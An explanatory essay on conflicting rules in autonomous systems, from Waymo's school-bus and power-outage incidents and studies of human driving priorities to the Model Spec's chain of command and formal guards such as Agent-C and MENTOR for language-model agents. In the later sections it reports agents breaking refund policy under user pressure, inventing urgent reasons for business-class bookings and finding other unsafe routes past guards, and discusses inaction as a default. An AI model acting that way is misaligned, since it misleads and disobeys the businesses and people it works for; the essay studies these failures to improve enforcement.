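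According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The demand for an extra check conflicted with the demand to keep traffic moving. The check depended on Waymo's own staff answering promptly, an assumption that fails abruptly when requests arrive together. For example, if staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 12 arrive, 120 will be waiting after an hour, and the next car to send one will wait 12 minutes. Waymo says that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

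According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so somebody may have had to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo suspended its service during the outage and directed its cars to pull over and park. It then began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures.

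The outage suggests that stopping is not always a safe fallback. A robot that halts in a cafeteria is mostly a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waiting can cause harm in those conditions, so a specification that assigns it zero risk is wrong.

### Driving past school buses

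American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after media reports that a Waymo car had not stopped for one. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such cases from the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

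Waymo's account of the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is an unusually clear example of conflicting rules in a deployed system. One rule kept the car stopped while the school bus had its lights on or its stop arm out. Another required it not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses. The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

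The boundary condition was therefore a stopped school bus that the car appeared to be impeding. This situation became common only when engineers changed the forecasts and left the wording of the rules the same, so checking the rules once, before the new release, would not have been enough. Abeywickrama and colleagues had warned that different assumptions about other road users could produce qualitatively different behaviour in an automated car.

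Waymo resolved the conflict with an update that makes its cars prioritise staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. The update reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district wanted a different remedy and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, as KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports. This would have prevented the conflict without relying on the software, but it would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day.

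At 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus because of a different failure. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Altogether, six vehicles passed the bus, including the one behind the Waymo car. Ranking one rule above another cannot help when somebody misreports the facts that determine whether the higher rule applies.

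NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the 2025 fix worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

In October 2023, clearing the road conflicted with staying put when a driverless taxi operated by Cruise pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it. Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because it lets other traffic pass, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. The rule therefore needs an exception for that case and a reliable way to detect it.

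Another recall, in May 2026, concerned Waymo cars that could slow down without stopping when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Stopping on a fast road exposes a car to the traffic behind it, but driving into deep water can make it lose control. Slowing down reduces both risks only a little.

### Counting both harm and obstruction

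Trials and incident reports have nearly opposite weaknesses. In a trial, researchers know how many runs there were and can test several policies under similar conditions. With the cafeteria data, they can also correct for crowd density. But a few hundred runs with slow robots cannot measure how often rare, serious injuries happen. The trials are also too short to show whether people change their habits. The participants in Michigan and Toulouse spent at most 50 minutes on the study, while some San Franciscans meet Waymo's cars every day.

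Incident reports cover fast traffic, large fleets and situations that nobody planned to test, such as thousands of dark traffic signals in one day. They rarely record how often a situation arose without going wrong. The 12 school bus citations date from about seven weeks. At NHTSA's figure of 2 million miles a week, the cars would have driven roughly 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. That rate is almost useless for judging how the cars behave around school buses, because hardly any of those miles were driven near one.

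The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if all 19 passes in Austin ended without a collision, the collision risk per pass could be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level.

Data on harm are much better than data on obstruction. Waymo claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and NPR reports that independent analyses support its claim to be safer. But crash rates do not include cars that block an ambulance without touching it. Ludwick's claim that passive cars disrupt traffic is plausible, but testing it requires data on disruption from before and after the cars became more assertive.

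Companies could settle much of this by publishing both rates for each software release, along with its driving policy. For school buses, they would report how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed. For dark signals, they would report how many junctions the cars crossed, how often they stopped there for more than a minute, and how many other vehicles they delayed. Comparing these counts with those for human drivers at the same places would show whether the cars were unusually cautious or aggressive.

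Serious injuries would still be too rare to be used to compare one release with the next. At 2 million miles a week, an event that happens once every 10 million miles would occur once or twice in two months, so comparisons would have to use more frequent events, such as hard braking for pedestrians.

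## Whether people agree on the order of priorities

Even with good counts of harm and obstruction, someone has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. A specification can most easily record a single order of priorities if people broadly share one. Researchers have looked for such an order in judgements of simulated driving, recordings of real drivers and a survey about fatal crashes. Only the recordings cover the choice between safety and progress that the car faces in the market square.

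### What people consider reasonable driving

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories for an autonomous car. Sixty-five people with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched videos of two trajectories through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

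On 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of the annotators picked the same trajectory. On 11%, the majority was 60% or smaller. Helou and colleagues scored each trajectory from the judgements and treated the higher-scoring one in each pair as the crowd's choice. The median annotator agreed with that choice on 84.1% of pairs.

This figure does not show how many people have different priorities. An annotator could disagree with the crowd because they care more about clearance than about lane keeping, or because they misjudged a distance on the screen. The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

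The researchers also tested how well formal rules predict the crowd's choices. Experts wrote 14 rules, each with a measure of violation, and ranked them in a rulebook without seeing the judgements. The car broke four rules on the average trajectory and broke none on only about 4% of trajectories, so most comparisons depended on which violations were worse. The rulebook left 118 pairs of trajectories unranked, mostly because one trajectory came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. The researchers used a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the violations, to choose between the trajectories in those pairs.

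| Method | All pairs | Pairs with a majority of at most 60% | Pairs with a majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the differences in violation scores. A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Both models learned from some of the scenarios and predicted the crowd's choices in others.

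*ScenicRules* uses the same judgements to test a different rulebook of 19 formal rules in ranked groups. This rulebook matched 80.9% of the crowd's choices. The scores of all these methods varied by about two percentage points between test runs, so the data do not show whether a strict order predicts people's judgements better or worse than a weighted sum.

The test also left out the four rules on progress and comfort, and Helou and colleagues had no rule on progress. So neither result shows how people would rank a ten-minute wait against a small loss of clearance.

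*ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining mismatch to differences between people, since the median annotator matched the crowd only 84% of the time. But a model could exceed 84%, because the crowd's choice is a single answer for each pair, and a perfect model would always match it. Even where more than 90% of the annotators agreed, the rulebook of Helou and colleagues was wrong on about 100 pairs (13%). The random forest used the same violation scores and was wrong on only 7%. About half of the rulebook's errors on these pairs therefore seem to come from how it combines the scores.

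### A different order for every scenario

People might agree on what matters most in each situation without using the same order everywhere. To test this, *ScenicRules* keeps the group of safety-critical rules at the top and chooses the best order of the other groups for each scenario. The share of matching choices rises to 86.0%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned orders appear to have been scored on the same judgements used to choose them. Four groups can be put in 24 orders, and a scenario has about 18 pairs on average. The default order is one of the 24, so picking the best can never lower the score. Even if everyone had the same priorities and differed only through random mistakes, some other order would fit better by chance in some scenarios.

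A test on new cases would choose the order using some of the pairs and score it on the rest. *ScenicRules* does this for another kind of tuning, which adjusts thresholds such as the minimum clearance. That tuning raises the score on new scenarios only from 80.9% to 81.8%.

A tuned order also gives a car no guidance in a scene that nobody has judged. To cover such scenes, engineers need to describe the circumstances in which each order applies.

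In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order of priorities ranks clearance above predictable driving, so it favours a lane change, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. *ScenicRules* attributes this preference to the pedestrians having caused the closeness. That is plausible, but the annotators did not give reasons, and they may have thought an abrupt swerve looked dangerous.

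For this scenario, the tuning program moves predictable driving above clearance. If an engineer used the same order elsewhere, it would also allow a car to drive up to people standing still. An exception for when pedestrians cause the closeness would distinguish the two cases.

### Small changes in wording

The results also depend on how engineers define each rule. *ScenicRules* compares three alternative definitions with the original rulebook, which matches 81.0% of choices when scored on the whole dataset.

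| Change to the rules | Match with the crowd | Pairs with a different choice | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Define "front", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

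Under the last definition, a car can have almost half its body in the oncoming lane and still comply. Changing this one rule lowered the match by two percentage points, more than the gap between the original rulebook and the random forest.

Redefining "front", "left" and "right" barely changed the match, but it changed the deciding rule for 251 pairs. This matters to an investigator asking why a car took one trajectory rather than another, because two rulebooks can lead to the same trajectory through different deciding rules. People who agree that clearance ranks above lane keeping may therefore still disagree about what the car should do until they also agree on how to measure both.

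### What drivers do

Unlike an annotator judging a video, a driver who waits at a junction loses time by doing so. In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) studied drone recordings of real traffic and asked what trade-off between safety and progress would explain each driver's choice. They analysed 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing.

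They compared weighted sums with satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. In their version, a driver judges an option by its safety if its safety score is at or below a threshold, and by its progress otherwise.

In one of their examples, a driver wants to turn right while another car speeds up. On scales from −1 to 1, waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 and 1. If safety has weight w and progress has weight 1 − w, waiting is at least as good when:

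0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w), or w ≥ 0.39

A driver who waits therefore gives safety at least 39% of the weight, and one who turns gives it at most 39%.

Weighted sums could explain every choice in the recordings. When the researchers assumed that each driver correctly anticipated what the others would do, satisficing explained 68% of choices at the intersection, 97% at the roundabout and all of them at the crossing. When they assumed instead that drivers looked only at their own best or worst possible outcome, satisficing explained between 57% and 72% of choices.

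A perfect score is weak evidence for weighted sums when each encounter can have its own weights. With two options, a weighted sum then fails to fit a choice only if the driver picks the option that is worse for both safety and progress.

The lower scores for satisficing are also weak evidence against ranking safety first. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a safe but slow option scores 0.1 for safety and −0.5 for progress. Satisficing values this option at −0.5 and an option with a safety score of −0.2 at −0.2, so it chooses the second, even though that option is below the threshold. A rulebook with a threshold would never do so. If drivers know what the others will do, such a rulebook can explain every choice that a weighted sum with positive weights can. The threshold only has to be just below the safety score of the chosen option, because every faster option is then too dangerous.

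Sarkar and colleagues found that the estimated weights clustered near the extremes, and concluded that drivers mostly focus on either safety or progress. Their method may have produced some of this clustering, because among all the weights that fit a choice, it selects those that give the chosen option the highest total. Any weight on safety from 39% to 100% fits the driver who waits, and the method selects 100%. It selects a safety weight of zero for the driver who turns.

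Their predictions are better evidence, because the researchers tested them on encounters they had not used for fitting. Weighted sums predicted choices more accurately at the intersection and the roundabout, and satisficing was more accurate at the crossing, where drivers are more careful. Faster drivers also tended to give safety less weight. But the researchers compared their predictions with predictions from equal weights on safety and progress, not from the best single pair of weights, so it is unclear how much drivers' priorities change between situations.

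A specification should not simply copy what drivers do. Speeding towards a roundabout shows that a driver gives safety little weight, but that is no reason to build a car with the same priorities.

### Forced choices about who dies

The best-known survey of priorities for autonomous vehicles is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

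The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players spared the young in roughly three-quarters of the dilemmas about age. The 130 countries with at least 100 players fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing people who crossed legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, but players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

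Clusters differed mostly in how strongly they held a preference. This is a problem for a worldwide set of weights, but less of a problem for a worldwide ranking, provided that all clusters rank the preferences in the same order.

The players chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want, and hope that governments will hold public consultations.

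The survey also reveals little about everyday driving. In every dilemma, the outcomes were certain and somebody had to die. Players could not slow down earlier, leave more room or wait. No dilemma involved a trade-off between time and risk, as the market square does. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford writes that he had expected to discuss whose life a car should save. The engineers were discussing how it should approach a crosswalk, which he came to see as the harder question.

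Awad and colleagues can reply that cars also distribute risk when nobody has to die. A car that moves away from a cyclist, for example, may move closer to an oncoming van. The general question therefore applies to ordinary driving, but people who would sacrifice one person to save five may not want a car to treat small risks the same way.

### Strict priority, weights and exceptions

Annotators' judgements of simulated driving support strict priority for the most serious harms. In one pair of trajectories, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that trajectory higher, but logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian higher. Overall accuracy doesn't show how serious such errors are because it gives them the same weight as errors about lane keeping.

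Strict priority matches people's judgements less well lower down the ranking. In another pair, one trajectory went slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on the right. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, but all 14 annotators preferred the trajectory that slightly broke the higher rule. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below a threshold learned from data, so that the rulebook could keep its order and still match the annotators' preferences.

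A weighted sum can handle this trade-off without a threshold, but the weights come from all the pairs together, and only about 14% of the pairs involved a collision. Engineers could give those pairs more influence during training, or keep collisions out of the sum and use weights only for less important demands.

Exceptions can make a single order work in more situations, so whether people have one order or many depends partly on how detailed the rules are. For example, the ranking could stay as it is if the rules made an exception for when a pedestrian causes the closeness between themselves and a car. But a car that misjudged who caused the closeness could stay near someone it should avoid.

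### Who should set the order

Regulators can use surveys to learn where the public would object, but majority opinion alone should not settle how much risk a minority bears. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. The proposal conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public here.

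The choice of participants also matters. Helou and colleagues recruited only experienced drivers, which made sense for judging driving but excluded children and many other people who encounter cars only as pedestrians. In the market square, these people bear most of the risk, though most of the time saved goes to the passengers.

Developers know best which conflicts occur on the road and how a change in wording affects the car. They also profit when their cars arrive sooner, so they should not decide alone how much risk to impose on others. It therefore seems sensible to divide the task as Censi and colleagues proposed, with public bodies setting the priorities on safety and developers ordering the rest. Regulators should also set the tolerated level of risk, after consulting pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. Developers should have to publish their order and exactly how they measure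 violations.

Researchers could test whether one order is enough by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. If people contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise. If their answers are stable but differ from other people's, they probably have different priorities, and no single order will satisfy everyone.

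Researchers should also compare a single order, a single order with thresholds and exceptions, and separate orders for different kinds of scene, using scenes that were not used to design them. The scenes should include long waits, and the participants should come from several countries and judge some scenes as pedestrians. If separate orders keep most of the five-point gain that *ScenicRules* reports, the extra complexity is probably worth it. If the gain disappears, a single order with a few exceptions would be easier to check and just as close to what people want.

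## Formal rules or written judgement for language-model agents

Developers have to express the chosen order of priorities in a form the machine can use. Most of the methods described so far use formulas, violation measures or weights. Language models have made prose a practical alternative, because they can apply written instructions to cases the instructions do not mention.

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a booking system or a customer database. It takes instructions from the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the person using it. While it works, it also reads web pages, emails and messages from other agents, any of which may contain further demands.

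### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a long prose document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Instructions at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Rules that only OpenAI can set or change |
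| Developer | Instructions from the business that builds on the model |
| User | Requests from the person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

To decide what to do, the model collects every instruction that might apply. It drops those that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher-ranked instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes. It follows the rest. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

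This is strict priority again, but it ranks the sources of demands instead of the demands. For example, a shop might tell its assistant to discuss only its own products, and a customer might ask about a rival's. The shop's instruction applies, however much the answer would help the customer. OpenAI accepts this because it expects overly restrictive businesses to lose users to competitors.

Text from other agents normally has no authority, because it reaches the model as a tool result or a quotation. If a user wants a summary of an email containing a request to reply by Friday, that request is part of the text to summarise. It becomes an instruction only if somebody with authority delegates authority to the email, for instance if the user writes "do what the email asks". The application labels each message with its source, so the ranking of authority depends on the environment assumption that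 these labels are correct.

### Judgement within the ranking

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

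Anthropic, a rival developer, also guides its models with a prose document, which it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents OpenAI's revision as a move towards this approach. But thezvi argues that the documents have grown further apart, because Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue while OpenAI's still consists of principles and rules of action. Both descriptions can be true, since both companies rely on a model to interpret prose but differ in how much of that prose covers actions and how much covers character.

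An example from the new Model Spec shows what interpretation adds. A user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, if this user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check with them and order it if they confirm the exception. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without checking.

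A formal rule could require confirmation before every order of sweets:

□(order_sweets → confirmed)

But this rule would also hold up the cupcakes. An engineer could add an exception for school events, then others for birthday presents and office parties. The model can get all of these cases right from a one-sentence instruction if it understands that the user is worried about impulse buying. It can also get some of them wrong, and nobody can list in advance which ones.

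In the example, the same person also wants conflicting things at different times. OpenAI lets the later instruction take precedence, provided the user makes clear that they are overriding the earlier one. thezvi would prefer to let people set rules that take considerable effort to override later.

Judgement has limits in the new version too. An agent booking a business trip to London must first propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and it may not exceed these limits even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another example, a user wants a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

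These examples largely take the place of the weights and violation measures in a formal specification. The 2025 version describes its specific instructions as templates for balancing goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Lying about a death to save $150 is wrong under almost any weighting of honesty and helpfulness, so the example gives a model little guidance on how to balance the two.

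A rule's level can also change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. thezvi notes that it used to be a root rule and regrets the change, because users can explicitly override user-level principles.

### Whether models follow the written rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. To measure compliance, it built a test of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, including the one that gives precedence to instructions with higher authority. In one conversation, a developer has set up a bot that may answer only in haiku. Each conversation comes with a description of what compliance would mean in that case.

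The test covers the whole document but averages fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to show how reliably a model follows any particular clause. A model that gets one case in ten wrong would still pass three independent tests of the same clause 73% of the time.

Experiments with customer service agents give a better idea of how often written rules fail. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of language models on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks with company policies. One policy required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make it, although its instructions explicitly included the policy.

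In the Model Spec's terms, the model let a user override a developer. Claude is not trained on OpenAI's document, so this case does not test it. But OpenAI's GPT-5 complied with the policies only 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages cover several policies, so they do not show how many failures came from users pushing the model to break a rule and how many from the model forgetting one.

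### From a sentence to a checked action

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce such policies with formal rules. It checks each tool call while the language model is still writing it and prevents calls that break a rule. Another of the retail policies requires the agent to confirm the customer's user ID, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In Agent-C's specification language, slightly shortened, the rule for looking up an order is:

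`before(get_order_details(order), True, f:find_user_id_by_email(email), output(f) != "user not found" && owner(order) == output(f) && exists(order))`

This rule lets the agent look up an order only if it has already searched for the customer by email, the search found someone, that person owns the order, and the order exists. The first condition is temporal, since it concerns the sequence of events. The rest depend on data, so Agent-C translates the whole rule into first-order logic and gives it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

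In one test case, a customer wants to return a digital camera and gives the order number. With DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent's output, the agent looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details without establishing who was asking. Agent-C handles the same request as follows:

1. The language model starts to write a call to `get_order_details`.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the record of everything the agent has done so far and asks the solver whether the longer record would still obey the rules.
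3. It would not, because the record contains no successful search for the customer.
4. Agent-C makes the model generate the call again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
5. It continues until the model produces a permitted call, such as the search by email, or runs out of attempts.

For models whose makers do not reveal the probabilities of every possible next word, Agent-C has to regenerate larger parts of the call.

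| Model | Compliance alone | Compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also complied with the policies. The compliance scores are perfect largely because a call that fails the check never runs. The completion scores, which are more informative, rose by about 4 percentage points, so the checks did not make these agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed about 25% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 29%.

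An agent can comply perfectly with a formula without complying perfectly with the sentence it came from. The policy accepts a name and postcode, but this formula accepts only an email address, so an agent following it alone would turn away customers the company meant to serve. The formula also covers only looking up an order, although the policy applies to every task. Other formulas can fill these gaps, but somebody has to notice the gaps first. The formula does add a sensible condition that the sentence leaves out, which is that the customer must own the order.

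### Making the agent finish the job

An agent can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing. One that never looks up an order satisfies the rule about identification, just as a parked car satisfies the rule about following distance. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds formal duties to the prohibitions. Its system takes its rules from a procedure manual that a company wrote for its human staff. One manual, for booking business trips, requires staff to check the distance before booking anything, bans flights for trips under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available.

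For a trip from x to y, the first two rules and the duty to book are:

¬book(x, y) W checked_distance(x, y)

□(short(x, y) → □¬book_flight(x, y))

◇booked(x, y)

The W stands for "weak until". The rule forbids the agent from booking until it has checked the distance, even if it never does. Each route has its own rules, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

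MENTOR then sets up a game like those in reactive synthesis, in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment chooses the result. A program works out which calls would make it impossible to comply and which would bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago straight away, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. If the agent then tries to stop without booking anything, MENTOR blocks that too.

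One language model translates the manual into formulas, another writes sample sequences of events and labels them as compliant or not, and a third resolves disagreements between the formulas and the labels. Agreement is some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but Anand and colleagues stress that it is not proof, especially if a rule is ambiguous. Compliance fell when they used weaker models for these tasks.

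Each task was run five times and counted as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding test, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would pass it only 77% of the time.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
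| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

With about 50 tasks per domain, the smallest gains, such as Haiku's 3 points in retail, could be due to chance. Some weaker models gained much more. Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks from another benchmark.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Other attempts to enforce rules have been less successful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for these agents. In one τ-bench study, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax.

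A high blocking rate can still leave many tasks unsafe if the agent keeps trying. If the agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the guard has a 94% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching all ten is only 54%. Blocking also doesn't help the agent find a safe way to complete the task. Anand and colleagues saw agents with other guards repeatedly make the same blocked calls.

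Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that the verifier tax, the drop in task completion when a guard is added, depends on the guard. The open model Qwen3-32B completed 26% of retail tasks without a guard, 10% with DynaGuard and 53% with Agent-C. A guard that steers the agent towards a permitted action can therefore raise the completion rate where a less precise guard lowers it. Agent-C's developers made these comparisons themselves, and the verifier tax finding comes from a single study, so independent tests could change either result. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

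Some researchers consider translation into formal language the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In tests by Aruta and colleagues, language models did better at translating into strategic logic but still made mistakes.

### When the rules conflict

Agent-C and MENTOR treat every rule as mandatory, so when rules genuinely conflict, neither chooses the less serious violation. Suppose a traveller needs to go 300 km, all the trains are full, and the manual bans flying for this trip. MENTOR does not let the agent finish until it has met its duty to book, so the agent keeps trying until it reaches a preset limit on calls, whereas a human clerk would phone the traveller.

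An exception in the manual could prevent this, like those in the SLEEC rules that Calinescu and colleagues propose for AI agents. The agent would book a trip *unless* no permitted transport is available, in which case it would tell the traveller. The conflict comes from an unstated assumption about the environment, that some permitted booking will eventually succeed. Checking the rules before deployment could expose the conflict, provided that the model of the booking system allows for full trains.

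The Model Spec specifies how to resolve every conflict between levels, and between earlier and later instructions at the same level. If two root rules conflict, the 2025 version makes inaction the default. Inaction is usually sensible before an agent has started a task but riskier halfway through, as it was for the Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of junctions. An agent that stops while moving payroll records from one system to another could leave some employees' records in neither system.

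The chain of command is less helpful when a single instruction contains competing demands. If a user asks for a cheap flight that also arrives early, both demands have the same rank, so the model has to decide how much an earlier arrival is worth or ask the user.

### Agents that the rules do not govern

MENTOR does not need to predict what other agents will do. If another agent buys the last economy seat, MENTOR records only a failed booking, which is one of the results the environment can choose in the game. MENTOR also limits the influence of outside text. A language model converts each written tool result into one of a few fixed labels, such as "500 km or more", or into no label. The agent still reads the full text, but its next call must pass the check regardless of any instructions in the text.

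Formal rules that check an agent's tool calls cover only that agent's own calls. If it hands part of the job to another agent, the rules do not automatically apply to the second agent's calls, so the developer has to apply the same check to both agents or restrict what the first may delegate. The new Model Spec includes a prose instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This instruction covers kinds of delegation that nobody listed, but it works only if the model complies.

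MENTOR also does not check what an agent writes to people. Anand and colleagues found that unprotected agents often booked business class after inventing an urgent reason. MENTOR can stop this because it takes the reason from the traveller's original request, which gave none. But it could not stop an agent from inventing a bereavement in a chat with an airline. The prose rule against lying covers both cases.

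### Dividing the work between prose and formulas

Supporters of formal rules can argue that writing a policy in prose does not ensure that a model will follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its instructions and still tried to break it, and a company that processes thousands of refunds cannot rely on a model that complies with its policies 77% of the time. Testers can also find a mistake in a formula and correct it once, because it recurs in every similar case, while a mistake in a model's judgement may appear in one conversation and not in the next.

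Supporters of prose can reply that formal checks guarantee only what somebody managed to write as a rule. No solver can determine whether a purchase is impulsive or whether a colleague would mind an email mentioning her pregnancy. Better models will also follow the same prose more reliably, whereas a formal rule that lacks an exception will not improve until somebody adds it.

Both arguments are good, but they apply to different kinds of demand. A $4,000 limit on a trip is easy to state exactly, the booking system records the amounts, and overspending may be hard to undo. There is little reason to leave the limit to a model's judgement when a program can add up the prices. The same is true of checking customers' identities before showing them their orders. Prose instructions are better for demands that depend on purpose, tone or privacy, and for telling the agent what to do when a check blocks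 it.

Existing systems already combine formal rules and written judgement to some extent. The Model Spec places judgement inside a fixed ranking, and MENTOR uses a language model to extract the facts that its formulas need. If the traveller writes that they "really have to be there", the language model has to judge whether this is an urgent reason. If it misjudges this, the formal check will approve or refuse business class on a false premise. A Waymo car passed a school bus after a similar error, when a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.
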